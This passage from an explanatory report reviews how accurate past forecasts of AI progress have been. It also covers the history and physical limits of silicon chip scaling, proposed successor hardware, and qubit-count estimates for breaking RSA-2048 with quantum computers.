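The 65% depends on averaging within categories first, which kept the seven compute predictions, out of 15 in total, from dominating the result. Averaging the individual predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%. The comparison with METR's time horizons is also uncertain, because the published graph of the forecast contained an error. Progress was 1.04 times as fast as in the forecasting model's central path and 0.66 times as fast as in the published graph.

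*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* repeated the exercise in August 2026 and put the pace at 70% to 90%. But it dropped some older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so part of the improvement may come from the change in the list. The least accurate quantitative prediction was for public attention to AI, which had not grown at all on the survey chosen to measure it. Another prediction was that the Chinese government would merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the update found no sign that it had.

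One of the authors told Second Thoughts that the 17% grade for AI's effect on research speed describes the pace of change, not the size of the speed-up.

A scenario is still far more accurate than most forecasts from early 2025 if events move at 75% of the speed it predicted. But its predictions up to the middle of the decade were mostly about coding, revenue and compute, which could be forecast by extending existing trends. Its harder predictions, about AI taking over research, are for 2027.

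### Forecasts that came too early

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, said that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger grades this as a miss, since the number of US radiologists rose 17%, from 30,723 in 2014 to 36,024 in 2023, and a shortage remains. His narrower claim about performance was more accurate. In a 2020 paper in *Nature*, McKinney and colleagues reported that an AI system detected breast cancer in mammograms more accurately than six radiologists. But radiologists also decide which scans a patient needs, consult other doctors and carry out procedures, and a hospital can adopt scan-reading software without dismissing any of them.

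Self-driving cars followed a similar course. In April 2019 Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. It had none in 2020. When it started a small paid service in Austin in June 2025, an employee rode in each car. Its rival Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in the Phoenix area in 2020, so the technology worked in one favourable place at about the time Musk named, but not at the scale he predicted.

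Executives' recent forecasts have also tended to be too early. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. The ledger lists this as a miss. In January 2026 the head of Anthropic's coding tool said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* put the share at over 80% of the code the company merged in May. The two figures presumably measure different things, and neither covers the rest of the software industry. With Todd's correction of six to 18 months, Amodei's forecast would be about right for Anthropic but still wrong for the industry as a whole.

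At Davos in January 2026, Amodei made the stronger forecast that AI would handle most software engineering from start to finish in six to 12 months. That period ends in January 2027.

Five of the ledger's 11 forecasts have been settled, and only the one about the olympiad medal came true. The other misses are Musk's prediction of an AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. This 20% success rate can't be compared with the results from forecasting panels, because the ledger consists of the most publicized predictions, which are likely to be extreme, and a forecast that comes true six months late gets the same grade as one that never does.

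AI forecasts look better in less selective lists. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review by the investor Nathan Benaich, makes predictions each year and grades them the next. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까*, reports that of last year's ten predictions, two were right, five partly right and three wrong. The report counts a prediction as fully right only if every condition in it holds. Lee points out that the latest edition also predicts "AGI 2027" without defining AGI, so Benaich will have to decide what the term meant when he grades the prediction a year from now. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026) grades eight predictions from Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay, which also predicted AGI by 2027. It counts three as on track and one, the decline of open-source models, as clearly wrong. The other four are still open or too early to grade.

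### Why test scores and real-world effects differ

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI's test scores, while many predictions about whole jobs and products gave dates that were too early. This is partly because the test-score forecasts are usually panel medians, while the famous predictions about jobs come from individuals, some of whom were selling the product. Todd and most other forecasters correctly expected little effect on GDP or employment by now.

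Developers can most easily improve models with reinforcement learning on tasks where a program can check the answer, such as mathematics and coding. According to 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines*, people in the industry hoped these gains would carry over to messier work, but during 2025 they mostly didn't. Forecasting questions also need clear answers, so organisers draw many of them from the same areas. A record made up of such questions will show AI progressing faster than it does in work that is hard to check.

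Other people also have to act before a capability has much effect. Observer reports that shoppers made little use of the AI agents that OpenAI and Perplexity launched in 2025, even as coding agents improved rapidly. Daniel Kokotajlo's 2021 scenario for the years to 2026 had a similar mix of errors. According to Astral Codex Ten, he expected AI to beat people at the negotiation game Diplomacy in 2025, but it did in 2022. He also expected a rise in AI-generated propaganda that did not happen.

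The risk tournament had the same problem outside AI. Experts' median forecast was that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and superforecasters' was 0.32 million, but the actual figure was 0.01 million. Building such machines takes money, sites and customers, whereas an AI developer can raise a test score on its own.

Revenue doesn't fit this explanation well. It depends on customers, and even the AI Digest's respondents, who expected very fast progress, predicted only about half of the total revenue for 2025. Software companies adopted coding tools quickly because they could buy them online and test the results themselves. Revenue also measures customers' spending, which can grow before their output does. Ramez Naam's comparison of benchmarks with work inside OpenAI and Google suggests AI systems are still much less dependable on ordinary research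 tasks than on tests.

### Trend rules against expert judgement

In the risk tournament, individual forecasters, including superforecasters, failed to beat two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than individual forecasts by about one standard deviation. This made it weakly better than assuming no change, but not better than extending the trend. The rules had an advantage because many of the 38 questions concerned rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly.

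Some evidence suggests that AI forecasters would also have been more accurate if they had extended trends more often. The AI Digest's respondents made their largest benchmark error on Cybench. Epoch AI's reading of their explanations suggests that several ignored the existing trend because the test seemed hard. Others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

However, extrapolating a trend requires the right data. Many respondents expected AI revenue to grow two- or threefold in 2025. Even tripling the true starting figure of $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, below the actual $30.4 billion. OpenAI accounted for $5.5 billion of that $6.4 billion and Anthropic for $0.9 billion, but Anthropic's revenue had been growing about tenfold a year. Tripling OpenAI's revenue and multiplying Anthropic's by ten gives $25.5 billion, which is much closer. When parts of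 a total grow at different rates, the fastest-growing part makes up more of it each year, so the total's growth rate rises even if no company's does.

One badly measured trend, the rate at which algorithms improve, spoiled the forecast from Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model. A comment on *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* quotes a retrospective by the blogger Scott Alexander, which found that she was close on spending and the price of compute. But she assumed that algorithms would become about 30% more efficient each year, and the real rate was about 200%. Over five years, her rate gives a 3.7-fold gain and the real rate gives a 243-fold gain. Her estimate came mainly from a study of how much compute developers needed to match AlexNet, an image-recognition system from 2012. Progress on that old task was much slower than at the frontier. Cotra had said she was less sure of this number than of any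 other in the model.

The most careful comparison of the two approaches comes from energy. *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts for the energy transition* (Meng, Way, Verdolini and Anadon, 2021) compared the actual 2019 costs of six technologies, including solar and wind power, with past expert forecasts and with the forecasts that Moore's and Wright's rules would have given from the data available at the time. The rules did better overall, and experts tended to give narrower ranges of uncertainty. Both approaches underestimated progress for almost all the technologies, probably because government policy and growing markets changed the whole sector.

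This result should apply best to the parts of AI that, like energy costs, have long records in a fixed unit, such as the price of compute or the size of training runs. A benchmark may have only two or three years of scores before it saturates, so the error in its slope is large, as the two FrontierMath extrapolations show. Experts may then improve the forecast by judging whether a new method, such as training models to reason, will last. In the risk tournament, AI progress surprised the domain experts clearly less than it surprised the superforecasters.

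There is no past data series for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), so no extrapolation rule can be compared with the experts' forecasts. A forecaster can extrapolate time horizons instead, but experts must then judge what time horizon would count as HLMI, and nobody has yet been able to score such a judgement.

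## The limits of silicon and its proposed successors

Forecasts of AI progress usually assume that developers will have more compute every year, which depends heavily on steady improvement in silicon chips. Engineers have predicted the end of that improvement since the 1970s. Many of the obstacles they predicted were real, but the chip industry got around most of them. The worst one stopped clock speeds from rising, though the number of transistors on a chip kept growing. Companies and governments have also backed several other kinds of machine to replace silicon, but none has done so.

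### Moore's two forecasts

Moore's law is the observation that the number of components on a chip doubles at regular intervals, now usually given as two years. Moore (1965), then research director at Fairchild Semiconductor, based it on an argument about cost in *Cramming More Components onto Integrated Circuits*. Putting more components on a chip spreads the cost of silicon and packaging over more of them, but also raises the chance that a defect ruins the chip. At any time, therefore, some number of components per chip gives the lowest cost per component. Moore put that number at 50 in 1965. It had roughly doubled every year, and he expected this to continue for at least ten years and reach 65,000 by 1975.

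The Los Angeles Times' *Silicon Valley's foundation stone* (2015) reports that Moore later said he had "blindly extrapolated" a trend that began with a single transistor in 1959. Starting from one transistor, 16 yearly doublings give 65,536. Hutcheson writes in *Moore's Law* that the forecast technically came true with a 16-kilobit memory chip.

Moore (1975) then predicted that growth would slow to a doubling every two years by the end of the decade. He attributed past growth to three causes, which Semiconductor Digest lists as smaller features, larger chips and cleverer design. He expected the first two to continue, but thought cleverer design could add only another factor of four. He now forecast several million components per chip within ten years. A 1-megabit memory chip of the mid-1980s, with one transistor and one capacitor for each bit, had a little over two million. Moore could predict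 a change in the growth rate because he looked at its causes, which a formula fitted to past component counts could not have done.

People soon used the name more loosely. Moore (1995), in *Lithography and the Future of Moore's Law*, wrote that it had come to mean almost anything in the industry that makes a straight line on a logarithmic plot. Even the standard versions differ. Doubling every 18 months gives about 100-fold growth in ten years, while doubling every two years gives 32-fold.

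### From forecast to roadmap

A new generation of chips needs new materials, software and manufacturing equipment, all ready at about the same time. In 1992 the US Semiconductor Industry Association began publishing a shared roadmap with targets for the next 15 years. Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan joined in 1998, and it became the *International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (ITRS). The 2001 edition assumed that Moore's law would continue and listed what the industry had to develop to stay on it. Red cells in its tables marked targets that nobody yet knew how to meet in a factory.

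The Computer History Museum calls Moore's prediction a self-fulfilling prophecy. Companies that expected their rivals to follow the schedule had a strong reason to spend whatever it took to keep up. The accuracy of Moore's law therefore reflects decades of coordinated investment as well as good forecasting. A new kind of computer starts without suppliers who work to a common timetable. Even for silicon, the industry's shared roadmap could not guarantee success. A chart in Gropp's *Moore's Law and Dennard Scaling* shows the expected dates for a given transistor gate length slipping by three years and then by five between later editions of it.

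### Dennard scaling and why it failed

In 1974 Robert Dennard and colleagues at IBM worked out how to make transistors smaller and faster without making chips hotter. The power that a transistor uses for switching is

P = αCV²f

where α is the share of the time that it switches, C is its capacitance (how much charge it stores per volt), V is the voltage and f is the clock frequency. Suppose that engineers divide every dimension and the voltage by k. Capacitance then falls to 1/k and V² to 1/k², while the frequency can rise by k, so each transistor uses 1/k² as much power. But k² times as many transistors fit in the same area, so the power per unit of area stays the same. With k = 1.4, each generation has about twice as many transistors, and they run 40% faster for the same heat.

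This worked only while the voltage kept falling. A transistor turns on at a threshold voltage, but a little current leaks through even below it. The leakage grows exponentially as designers lower the threshold, at a rate that depends on temperature and not on the transistor's size. According to the figures in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006), lowering the threshold by 100 millivolts increases leakage about tenfold in a hot chip. By the 90-nanometre generation, which ran at 1 to 1.2 volts, leakage was a significant part of total power. Lowering the supply and threshold voltages further would have increased the power needed for the same performance. With the supply voltage fixed, each smaller and faster transistor uses as much power as the old one, so the heat per unit of area doubles every generation.

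Designers had already used up much of the room for extra heat. Horowitz, Alon and colleagues found in *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* that clock frequency had roughly doubled each generation, faster than transistors improved, because designers also split the work into shorter steps. Power per unit of area rose about 30-fold. According to Sandia National Laboratories, air could no longer cool the chips cheaply above about 100 watts, and clock speeds stopped rising at around 3 gigahertz (GHz, billions of cycles a second) in 2004.

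### The roadmap's clock-speed forecasts

The 2001 ITRS forecasts showed clock speeds continuing to rise. Gropp puts the practical limit since 2006 at about 4 GHz, and the last column compares the forecasts with that speed.

| Year | Clock speed forecast in 2001 | Multiple of 4 GHz |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 5.2 GHz | 1.3 |
| 2010 | 11.5 GHz | 2.9 |
| 2013 | 19.3 GHz | 4.8 |
| 2016 | 28.8 GHz | 7.2 |

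The forecasts did not improve immediately after clock speeds stalled. Sandia reports that the 2006 figures implied 20 GHz by 2012, with growth of almost 18% a year. ITRS cut its forecast growth rate to about 8% in 2007 and to 4.3% in 2012. Sandia also found that the old forecasts were right about how fast a single transistor could switch. The mistake was to assume that a whole processor could run that fast. The forecast clock speeds depended on two projections in the 2001 edition, that the supply voltage would fall to 0.4 volts by 2016 and that the allowable power of a high-performance chip would rise to 288 watts.

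One defense of ITRS is that these numbers were targets. In 2001 it warned that treating every number as certain would be "a serious mistake". A forum comment, *Did the industry predict these problems and their consequences?*, points out that engineers had known about leakage since Dennard's 1974 paper. Its author was puzzled that ITRS did not add maximum power to its list of limits on clock speed until 2007, and asked Dennard whether the earlier numbers were failed predictions or ambitious targets. Dennard would not say, but he did remark, "Betting against Moore's Law was often a losing game."

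### Predictions that Moore's law would end

Many of the early predictions concerned optical lithography, which prints circuits on silicon by shining light through a patterned mask. Semiconductor Engineering's *Favorite Forecast Fallacies* mentions claims from 1977 and 1986 that the method was finished. siliconindia's *The triumph of modern lithography* describes a supposed barrier at one micron (1,000 nanometres) in the 1980s, which led the industry to plan a move to X-rays. In the 1990s Moore said he had "no idea what will happen beyond 0.18 microns", according to *More on Moore* (2005). MIT Technology Review's *Chips Go Nano* describes the next barrier, at 100 nanometres.

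| Prediction | Limit | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1977 and 1986 | Optical lithography near its end | Factories still used it decades later |
| 1980s | One micron, because of the wavelength of light | Optical lithography went far below one micron, and X-rays never replaced it |
| 1990s (Moore) | 0.18 microns, because of optics and materials | Chips at 0.18 microns were routine by 2005 |
| 1999 (ITRS) | 100 nanometres by 2005, with many problems unsolved | 90-nanometre chips were on sale by 2004, but clock speeds stalled |
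| 2010 (ITRS) | Doubling time rises to three years after 2013 | Roughly right for some leading chips |

The standard formula for the smallest feature that light can print shows why the one-micron barrier looked solid:

smallest feature = c × wavelength / NA

NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens collects, and c depends on the printing process. With typical values for the early 1980s (c = 0.8, a wavelength of 436 nanometres and NA = 0.35), the smallest feature is almost exactly 1,000 nanometres. Engineers later reduced c to 0.28 and the wavelength to 193 nanometres, and raised NA to 1.35, which requires water between the lens and the chip. With these values, the smallest feature is 40 nanometres. The forecasters had the physics right but assumed the engineering values would not change.

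The 2010 forecast reported in Wikipedia's *Moore's law* predicted a slowdown rather than a halt. Nvidia's largest chip had 7.1 billion transistors in 2012 and 80 billion in 2022, a doubling time of just under three years. Part of that growth came from making the chip bigger.

In September 2022, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Moore's law was dead, while Intel's Pat Gelsinger disagreed. Huang's main complaint was that chips were no longer getting cheaper. Moore's original argument concerned the number of components per chip at which each component cost the least, so his law can fail in that sense even while the number on the largest chips keeps rising. *Moore on Moore* recounts a joke by Intel's Mark Bohr that the end of the law is always ten years away.

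Transistor shrinking could still end, even though past predictions of its end have failed. Physics World quotes Moore as saying that the walls "keep receding", but he also warns that the speed of light and the size of atoms will eventually stop further shrinking.

### Parallel and specialised chips

According to slides by Burger, the power limit slowed the performance growth of a single ordinary processor from 52% a year, doubling every 20 months, to 20% a year, doubling every 46 months. Chip designers turned to putting many processors on one chip.

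Parallel processors can do the same work with less power because slower circuits can run at a lower voltage. Suppose halving a unit's frequency lets its voltage fall by 30%. Two of these slower units do as much work as the original, but by the formula above they use 2 × 0.5 × 0.7², or 49%, of the power. In 2006 Dennard and colleagues calculated that shrinking from 65 to 32 nanometres could put four times as many processors on a chip, each about 32% faster, giving about 5.3 times the throughput without increasing the chip's total power.

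The catch is that the work must divide into parts that can run at the same time. If a fraction p of a program can use n processors and the rest can use only one, the speed-up is

1 / ((1 − p) + p/n)

With 1,000 processors, a program that is 95% parallel runs about 20 times as fast as it does on one, and a program that is 99.9% parallel runs 500 times as fast. Neural networks benefit more than most software because their matrix multiplications contain huge numbers of independent steps.

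By 2012, graphics processing units (GPUs), developed for video games, had hundreds of small processors. That year, Alex Krizhevsky and colleagues used two GPUs to train AlexNet, which led many researchers to adopt deep learning. Google took this parallelism further in 2015 with its first Tensor Processing Unit, which had 65,536 multipliers. It ran at only 0.7 GHz but could do 92 trillion low-precision operations a second.

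Smaller transistors account for surprisingly little of the later improvement. In a 2023 talk at the Hot Chips conference, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, divided a thousandfold gain in the speed of the company's chips on AI tasks over ten years into four factors:

| Source of the gain | Factor |
|---|---|
| Numbers with fewer bits | 16 |
| Instructions that do more work at once | 12.5 |
| Better manufacturing, including smaller transistors | 2.5 |
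| Skipping multiplications by zero | 2 |

The largest factor in the thousandfold gain came from replacing 32-bit numbers with 8-bit ones, a reduction that has a limit because a number needs at least one bit. A forecaster therefore has to estimate how much more each cause can contribute, as Moore did in 1975, rather than extend the total and assume another thousandfold gain in the next decade.

### How much room is left

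Thermodynamics sets a minimum energy for ordinary computing. Rolf Landauer of IBM argued in 1961 that erasing one bit of information must release at least

E = kT ln 2

of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. The limit applies to erasing information, so a machine that never erased any could in principle go below it, but nobody has built a practical one.

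Real chips will run into other limits long before this one. Transistors need a large energy margin so that heat doesn't flip them by accident, and sending most signals takes energy to charge a wire. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu (2023) accounted for both energy requirements in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* and estimated that conventional chips could reach about 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit operations per joule, roughly 200 times the efficiency of chips at the time. Each operation would still use about 74,000 times the Landauer energy for one bit.

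A 200-fold gain is 7.6 doublings. If efficiency doubled every two years from 2023, chips would reach the estimated limit around 2038. The estimate is very uncertain, and a fourfold error in either direction would move the date by four years. Still, any rival that does not mature until the 2030s will have to compete with silicon chips far more efficient than today's.

### Earlier successors

IBM spent more than a decade on computers made from Josephson junctions, in which a thin barrier separates two superconductors. These switches could change state in about ten trillionths of a second and used very little power. In 1980 Wilhelm Anacker, who led the project, argued for a fast mainframe cooled by liquid helium to within a few degrees of absolute zero. IBM ended the main effort in 1983. It had trouble making a fast enough memory chip, and silicon would have closed much of the gap during the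 delay. The junctions worked, and Japanese laboratories continued the research.

Optical computing attracted similar hopes in the 1980s because light beams can cross without disturbing each other and can carry many signals at once. In January 1990 Alan Huang's team at Bell Labs demonstrated an experimental processor that used light for its logic, and hoped that later versions would far outperform electronic computers. It ran at only about a million cycles a second, when personal computers ran at tens of millions. Logic is difficult with light because one signal in a logic gate has to control another, and light beams normally don't affect each other. Optical gates therefore needed special materials, and they were large and used too much energy. David Miller, whose work on optical switches made the Bell Labs processor possible, later listed the requirements for optical logic in *Are optical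 transistors the logical next step?* (2010). For example, each gate has to drive at least two others and clean up a weakened signal, which electronic transistors do easily. Optics did succeed in carrying data over long distances.

Japan's government launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982, keeping silicon but changing how the computer worked. It planned parallel machines that would reason with logical rules and converse in ordinary language. They were meant to perform 100 million to a billion logical inferences a second, at least a thousand times more than existing machines. After ten years and more than $400 million, the best machines had reached about the lower end of that range, but almost nobody wanted them. Ordinary workstations could by then run the same kind of software fast enough at a much lower price, and writing rules by hand had proved a poor way to build AI. A forecaster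 could have predicted the machines' speed fairly accurately and still been badly wrong about the project's influence on computing.

HP's memristor was supposed to replace both memory chips and storage. A memristor is a component whose resistance depends on the current that has passed through it, so it keeps data without power. HP researchers announced in 2008 that they had made one, and in 2010 the company planned to sell memristor memory with the chip maker Hynix by about 2013. In 2014 HP made the component central to a new computer called The Machine. A year later it switched the design to conventional memory chips, and it never sold the promised memristor memory. The devices were hard to make consistently in large numbers, while flash memory, their main competitor, kept getting cheaper.

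### Neuromorphic machines

GESDA expects "transformative breakthroughs" in neuromorphic and optical computing within five to seven years. It does not define a breakthrough, but its outlooks for each technology are a little more specific.

In a typical neuromorphic chip, each artificial neuron keeps a running total. In a simple version,

v(t+1) = λ·v(t) + the weighted sum of incoming spikes

where λ is slightly below 1, so the total slowly leaks away. When v reaches a threshold, the neuron sends a spike and resets. Neurons that receive no spikes have little to do, so the chip saves energy when only a few are active. Intel's Hala Point, one of the largest such systems, has 1,152 Loihi 2 chips and emulates up to 1.15 billion neurons.

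In *Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (2025), Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to the Loihi 2 chip. They reported up to three times the throughput for half the energy of a standard model on a GPU. However, the results were preliminary, the GPU was a small, low-power one, and GPT-3 already had over 400 times as many parameters in 2020.

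The main obstacle to neuromorphic computing is training. Deep learning adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would affect the error. In a spiking network, such a change usually leaves the spikes unchanged and occasionally adds or removes one, so the standard method gets no useful signal. Researchers use approximations, but GESDA says performance still lags significantly behind deep learning. It also blames a lack of shared software. GESDA expects that in five years, neuromorphic algorithms for controlling small robots will still be in research settings, and that in ten years, the approach will dominate AI for robots and other machines that work with sensors.

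### Photonic machines

Today's photonic processors avoid the problem of optical logic by using light only for multiplication and leaving logic to electronics. The chip sets the brightness of a beam to represent one number, then sends the beam through a device that transmits a fraction of the light equal to the second number. A detector adds up the light from many beams, so one pass can do much of a matrix multiplication.

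In *Universal photonic artificial intelligence acceleration* (2025), researchers at the start-up Lightmatter described a processor that ran standard networks for images, language and Atari games with nearly the accuracy of electronic chips. This is an advance over earlier photonic chips, which mostly ran small demonstrations. The processor did 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations a second and used about 80 watts, or 0.8 trillion operations per joule. Nvidia's H100, from 2022, has a rated peak of about 1.4 trillion per joule at similar precision. If GPU efficiency doubled every two years from the H100's level, a photonic chip would need to become about 14 times as efficient in six years to match GPUs.

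Photonic chips need a lot of light to compute precisely. A beam of N photons fluctuates by about √N, so distinguishing 256 brightness levels (8 bits) takes roughly 256², or 65,536, photons, and each further bit takes four times as many. Converting signals between light and electronics also uses energy. GESDA adds that photonic chips use wavelengths measured in microns, so their parts are unlikely ever to be as small as silicon transistors. Even so, GESDA expects photonic hardware to become a mainstream AI technology within five years.

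### Analog in-memory machines

Moving data often takes more energy than calculating with it. In a 2014 talk, Mark Horowitz estimated that fetching a 32-bit number from a separate memory chip took over 100 times as much energy as multiplying it. Analog in-memory chips reduce this energy use by multiplying where the weights are stored.

The chip holds each weight as the conductance of a memory cell in a grid and applies the inputs as voltages. The current through a cell is its conductance times the voltage, and the currents in a column add up along the shared wire:

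I = G₁V₁ + G₂V₂ + … + GₙVₙ

Each column calculates one entry of the result, and all the columns work at once. Some designs use memristor-like cells, so HP's component is still used, but in a different role.

In 2023 Manuel Le Gallo and colleagues at IBM reported that a chip with 64 such grids classified the small images in the CIFAR-10 test with almost 93% accuracy. Work on language models has gone further in simulation than in hardware. In *Analog Foundation Models* (2025), Julian Büchel and colleagues trained models with one to four billion parameters to tolerate the expected noise. Under simulated noise, these models performed about as well as models with 4-bit weights.

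The main difficulty is the cells, whose conductance varies from one to the next and drifts over time. The chip also has to convert the analog currents back into digital numbers, which can use up much of the energy it saved. A large model needs enough cells for all its weights, because rewriting cells is slow. GESDA expects memory-based hardware to reach commercial scale within five years, mainly because of demand for more efficient deep-learning chips. It also expects that hardware to suit neuromorphic computing, so the first big market for a brain-like chip may be running conventional neural networks.

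## Quantum computing timelines and their bearing on machine learning

Quantum computing forecasts can focus on one well-defined task, breaking the public-key encryption that protects most internet traffic, so they can be more specific than GESDA's forecasts about neuromorphic and photonic machines. Security specialists call a quantum computer large enough to do this a cryptographically relevant quantum computer (CRQC), and governments and banks want to know when someone will build one. A CRQC might not be useful for machine learning, so its arrival date is only part of the answer to whether quantum computers will take over work from silicon.

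### Qubits and Shor's algorithm

The state of a qubit consists of two numbers called amplitudes, one for 0 and one for 1. Measuring the qubit gives 0 or 1, and the squared size of each amplitude is the probability of that result. A group of n qubits has 2^n amplitudes, so 30 qubits have about a billion. But measuring 30 qubits gives only 30 bits, so a quantum computer can't try a billion answers and read off the best one. It gains an advantage only when an algorithm makes the amplitudes of wrong answers cancel out and those of right answers add up.

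In 1994, Peter Shor found a quantum algorithm for factoring large numbers. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of working out which two primes were multiplied to get a very large number N. Shor's algorithm uses the remainders left when the powers of a smaller number g are divided by N. With N = 15 and g = 7, the remainders 7, 4, 13 and 1 repeat with a period of 4. Raising 7 to half the period gives 49, and the numbers on either side of it, 48 and 50, share the factors 3 and 5 with 15. For the 2,048-bit (617-digit) numbers used in RSA-2048, no known classical method can find the period in a reasonable time, but a quantum computer can find it through interference.

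### Noise and error correction

Heat, stray fields and vibrations disturb qubits, and operations on them sometimes fail. If 0.1% of operations fail, a calculation with 1,000 operations has a 37% chance of finishing without an error, and one with 10,000 has almost no chance. In a talk, the Caltech physicist John Preskill (2025) estimated that existing machines can perform thousands of two-qubit operations. Breaking RSA-2048 encryption would take billions of operations.

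A classical computer can protect a bit by storing three copies and taking a majority vote. This doesn't work for qubits because an unknown quantum state can't be copied, and measuring a qubit destroys its superposition. Quantum error-correcting codes instead spread the state of one logical qubit over many physical qubits. The machine repeatedly checks whether groups of neighbouring qubits are consistent with each other, which reveals errors but not the state itself. A classical program called the decoder then works out which errors probably occurred.

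The standard method for superconducting chips is the surface code, which needs only a flat grid of qubits connected to their nearest neighbours. The size of the grid depends on the code's distance, d, which is the smallest number of physical errors that can change the logical qubit without detection. Sevilla and Riedel (2020), in *Forecasting timelines of quantum computing*, use an approximation equivalent to

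logical error rate = 0.03 × (p / 0.01)^((d+1)/2)

where p is the physical error rate and each logical qubit takes (2d − 1)² physical qubits. If p is 0.1%, raising d by 2 makes logical errors ten times rarer. A distance of 11 needs 441 physical qubits and gives about 3 errors in 100 million, and a distance of 21 needs 1,681 and gives about 3 in 10 trillion.

If p is 2%, raising d by 2 doubles the logical error rate instead. The threshold between the two cases is about 1%. Above it, "all your attempts to error-correct just make things worse," the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in Discover's *Quantum Computing Is Beginning to Take Shape*. In late 2024 Google showed that a logical qubit on its 105-qubit Willow chip became more reliable as the code got larger, which meant the chip's error rate was below the threshold.

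### What determines the date

The date of a CRQC depends on how quickly engineers can add physical qubits, how far they can lower the error rate, how many physical qubits each logical qubit needs, and how many logical qubits and operations the algorithm requires. A lower error rate reduces the number of physical qubits needed per logical qubit. This table uses Sevilla and Riedel's formula, with their target of one logical error in 10¹⁸ and their estimate that RSA-2048 requires about 4,100 logical qubits.

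| Physical error rate | Physical qubits per logical qubit | Total for RSA-2048 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 47,000 | 190 million |
| 0.1% | 4,000 | 16 million |
| 0.01% | 900 | 3.7 million |

Lowering the error rate from 0.5% to 0.1% saves more qubits than lowering it from 0.1% to 0.01%, because the overhead of error correction rises steeply near the error-correction threshold. A chip with twice as many qubits but a slightly higher error rate can therefore be further from breaking RSA, and a forecast based only on qubit counts would miss this.

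If the number of good qubits doubles every two years, halving the number an application needs brings its expected arrival forward by two years. Better algorithms and error-correcting codes can therefore change the forecast even if the hardware doesn't change.

### How the requirement fell

In *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers in 8 hours*, Gidney and Ekerå (2019) estimated that breaking RSA-2048 would take 20 million physical qubits. They assumed a square grid of superconducting qubits, an error rate of 0.1%, a microsecond for each round of error correction, and 10 microseconds for the control system to react to a measurement. By their formulas, the computation needs about 6,200 logical qubits and 2.6 billion Toffoli gates, each of which flips one bit if two others are both 1.

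Craig Gidney, of Google, later cut the number of qubits to under a million with the same hardware assumptions. Gidney (2025), in *How to factor 2048 bit RSA integers*, takes most of the savings from three changes:

- The calculation works with remainders modulo many small primes (22 bits each in one of his examples) and keeps only the leading bits of the result, so it never has to hold a full 2,048-bit number in its working memory.
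- A denser code stores logical qubits that the algorithm isn't using at the moment.
- A cheaper procedure prepares "magic states", the special states that the surface code needs for Toffoli gates.

Gidney's algorithm needs about 1,400 logical qubits, so the twentyfold reduction in physical qubits came about equally from using fewer logical qubits and from using fewer physical qubits for each one. The calculation now takes up to a week instead of 8 hours. Twenty million qubits for 8 hours is 160 million qubit-hours, and a million qubits for a week is 168 million, so Gidney's machine would be far smaller but might have to do about as much work in total. It would also have to run for days without a serious fault.

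Several estimates from 2026 are lower still, but most assume different hardware. *The Pinnacle Architecture* (2026) lowers the estimate to 100,000 qubits by using quantum low-density parity-check (LDPC) codes, which pack many logical qubits into one block but need connections between distant physical qubits. *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits* (2026) uses superconducting qubits designed to make bit-flips (accidental swaps of 0 and 1) extremely rare. The error-correcting code then has to correct mainly one other type of error, which takes far fewer qubits.

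| Estimate for RSA-2048 | Physical qubits | Running time | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gidney and Ekerå | 20 million | 8 hours | Flat grid, 0.1% errors |
| Gidney | Under 1 million | Under a week | Same as above |
| *The Pinnacle Architecture* | Under 100,000 | Nearly a month | Ten connections per qubit, some over long distances |
| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, small version | 23,000 | 3.14 days | No bit-flips, 0.05% phase-flips |
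| *Shor's algorithm compiled on cat qubits*, fast version | 611,000 | 1.25 hours | No bit-flips, 0.05% phase-flips |

The assumption of no bit-flips is strong. Running 23,000 qubits for 3.14 days adds up to about 200 years of qubit time, so even limiting the expected number of bit-flips to one per run would require each qubit to average about 200 years between flips. The French start-up Alice & Bob reported bit-flip times of more than an hour in 2025. A design that corrected occasional bit-flips could tolerate shorter times but would need more qubits.

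*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) raises similar doubts about the Pinnacle design, whose codes have not been extensively simulated and lack efficient decoders. It instead uses a flat grid of half a million qubits to break the 256-bit elliptic-curve encryption that cryptocurrencies use. A smaller machine may therefore be able to break some common encryption than RSA-2048 requires on comparable hardware, in which case the date of a CRQC would depend on which encryption system the forecaster has in mind.

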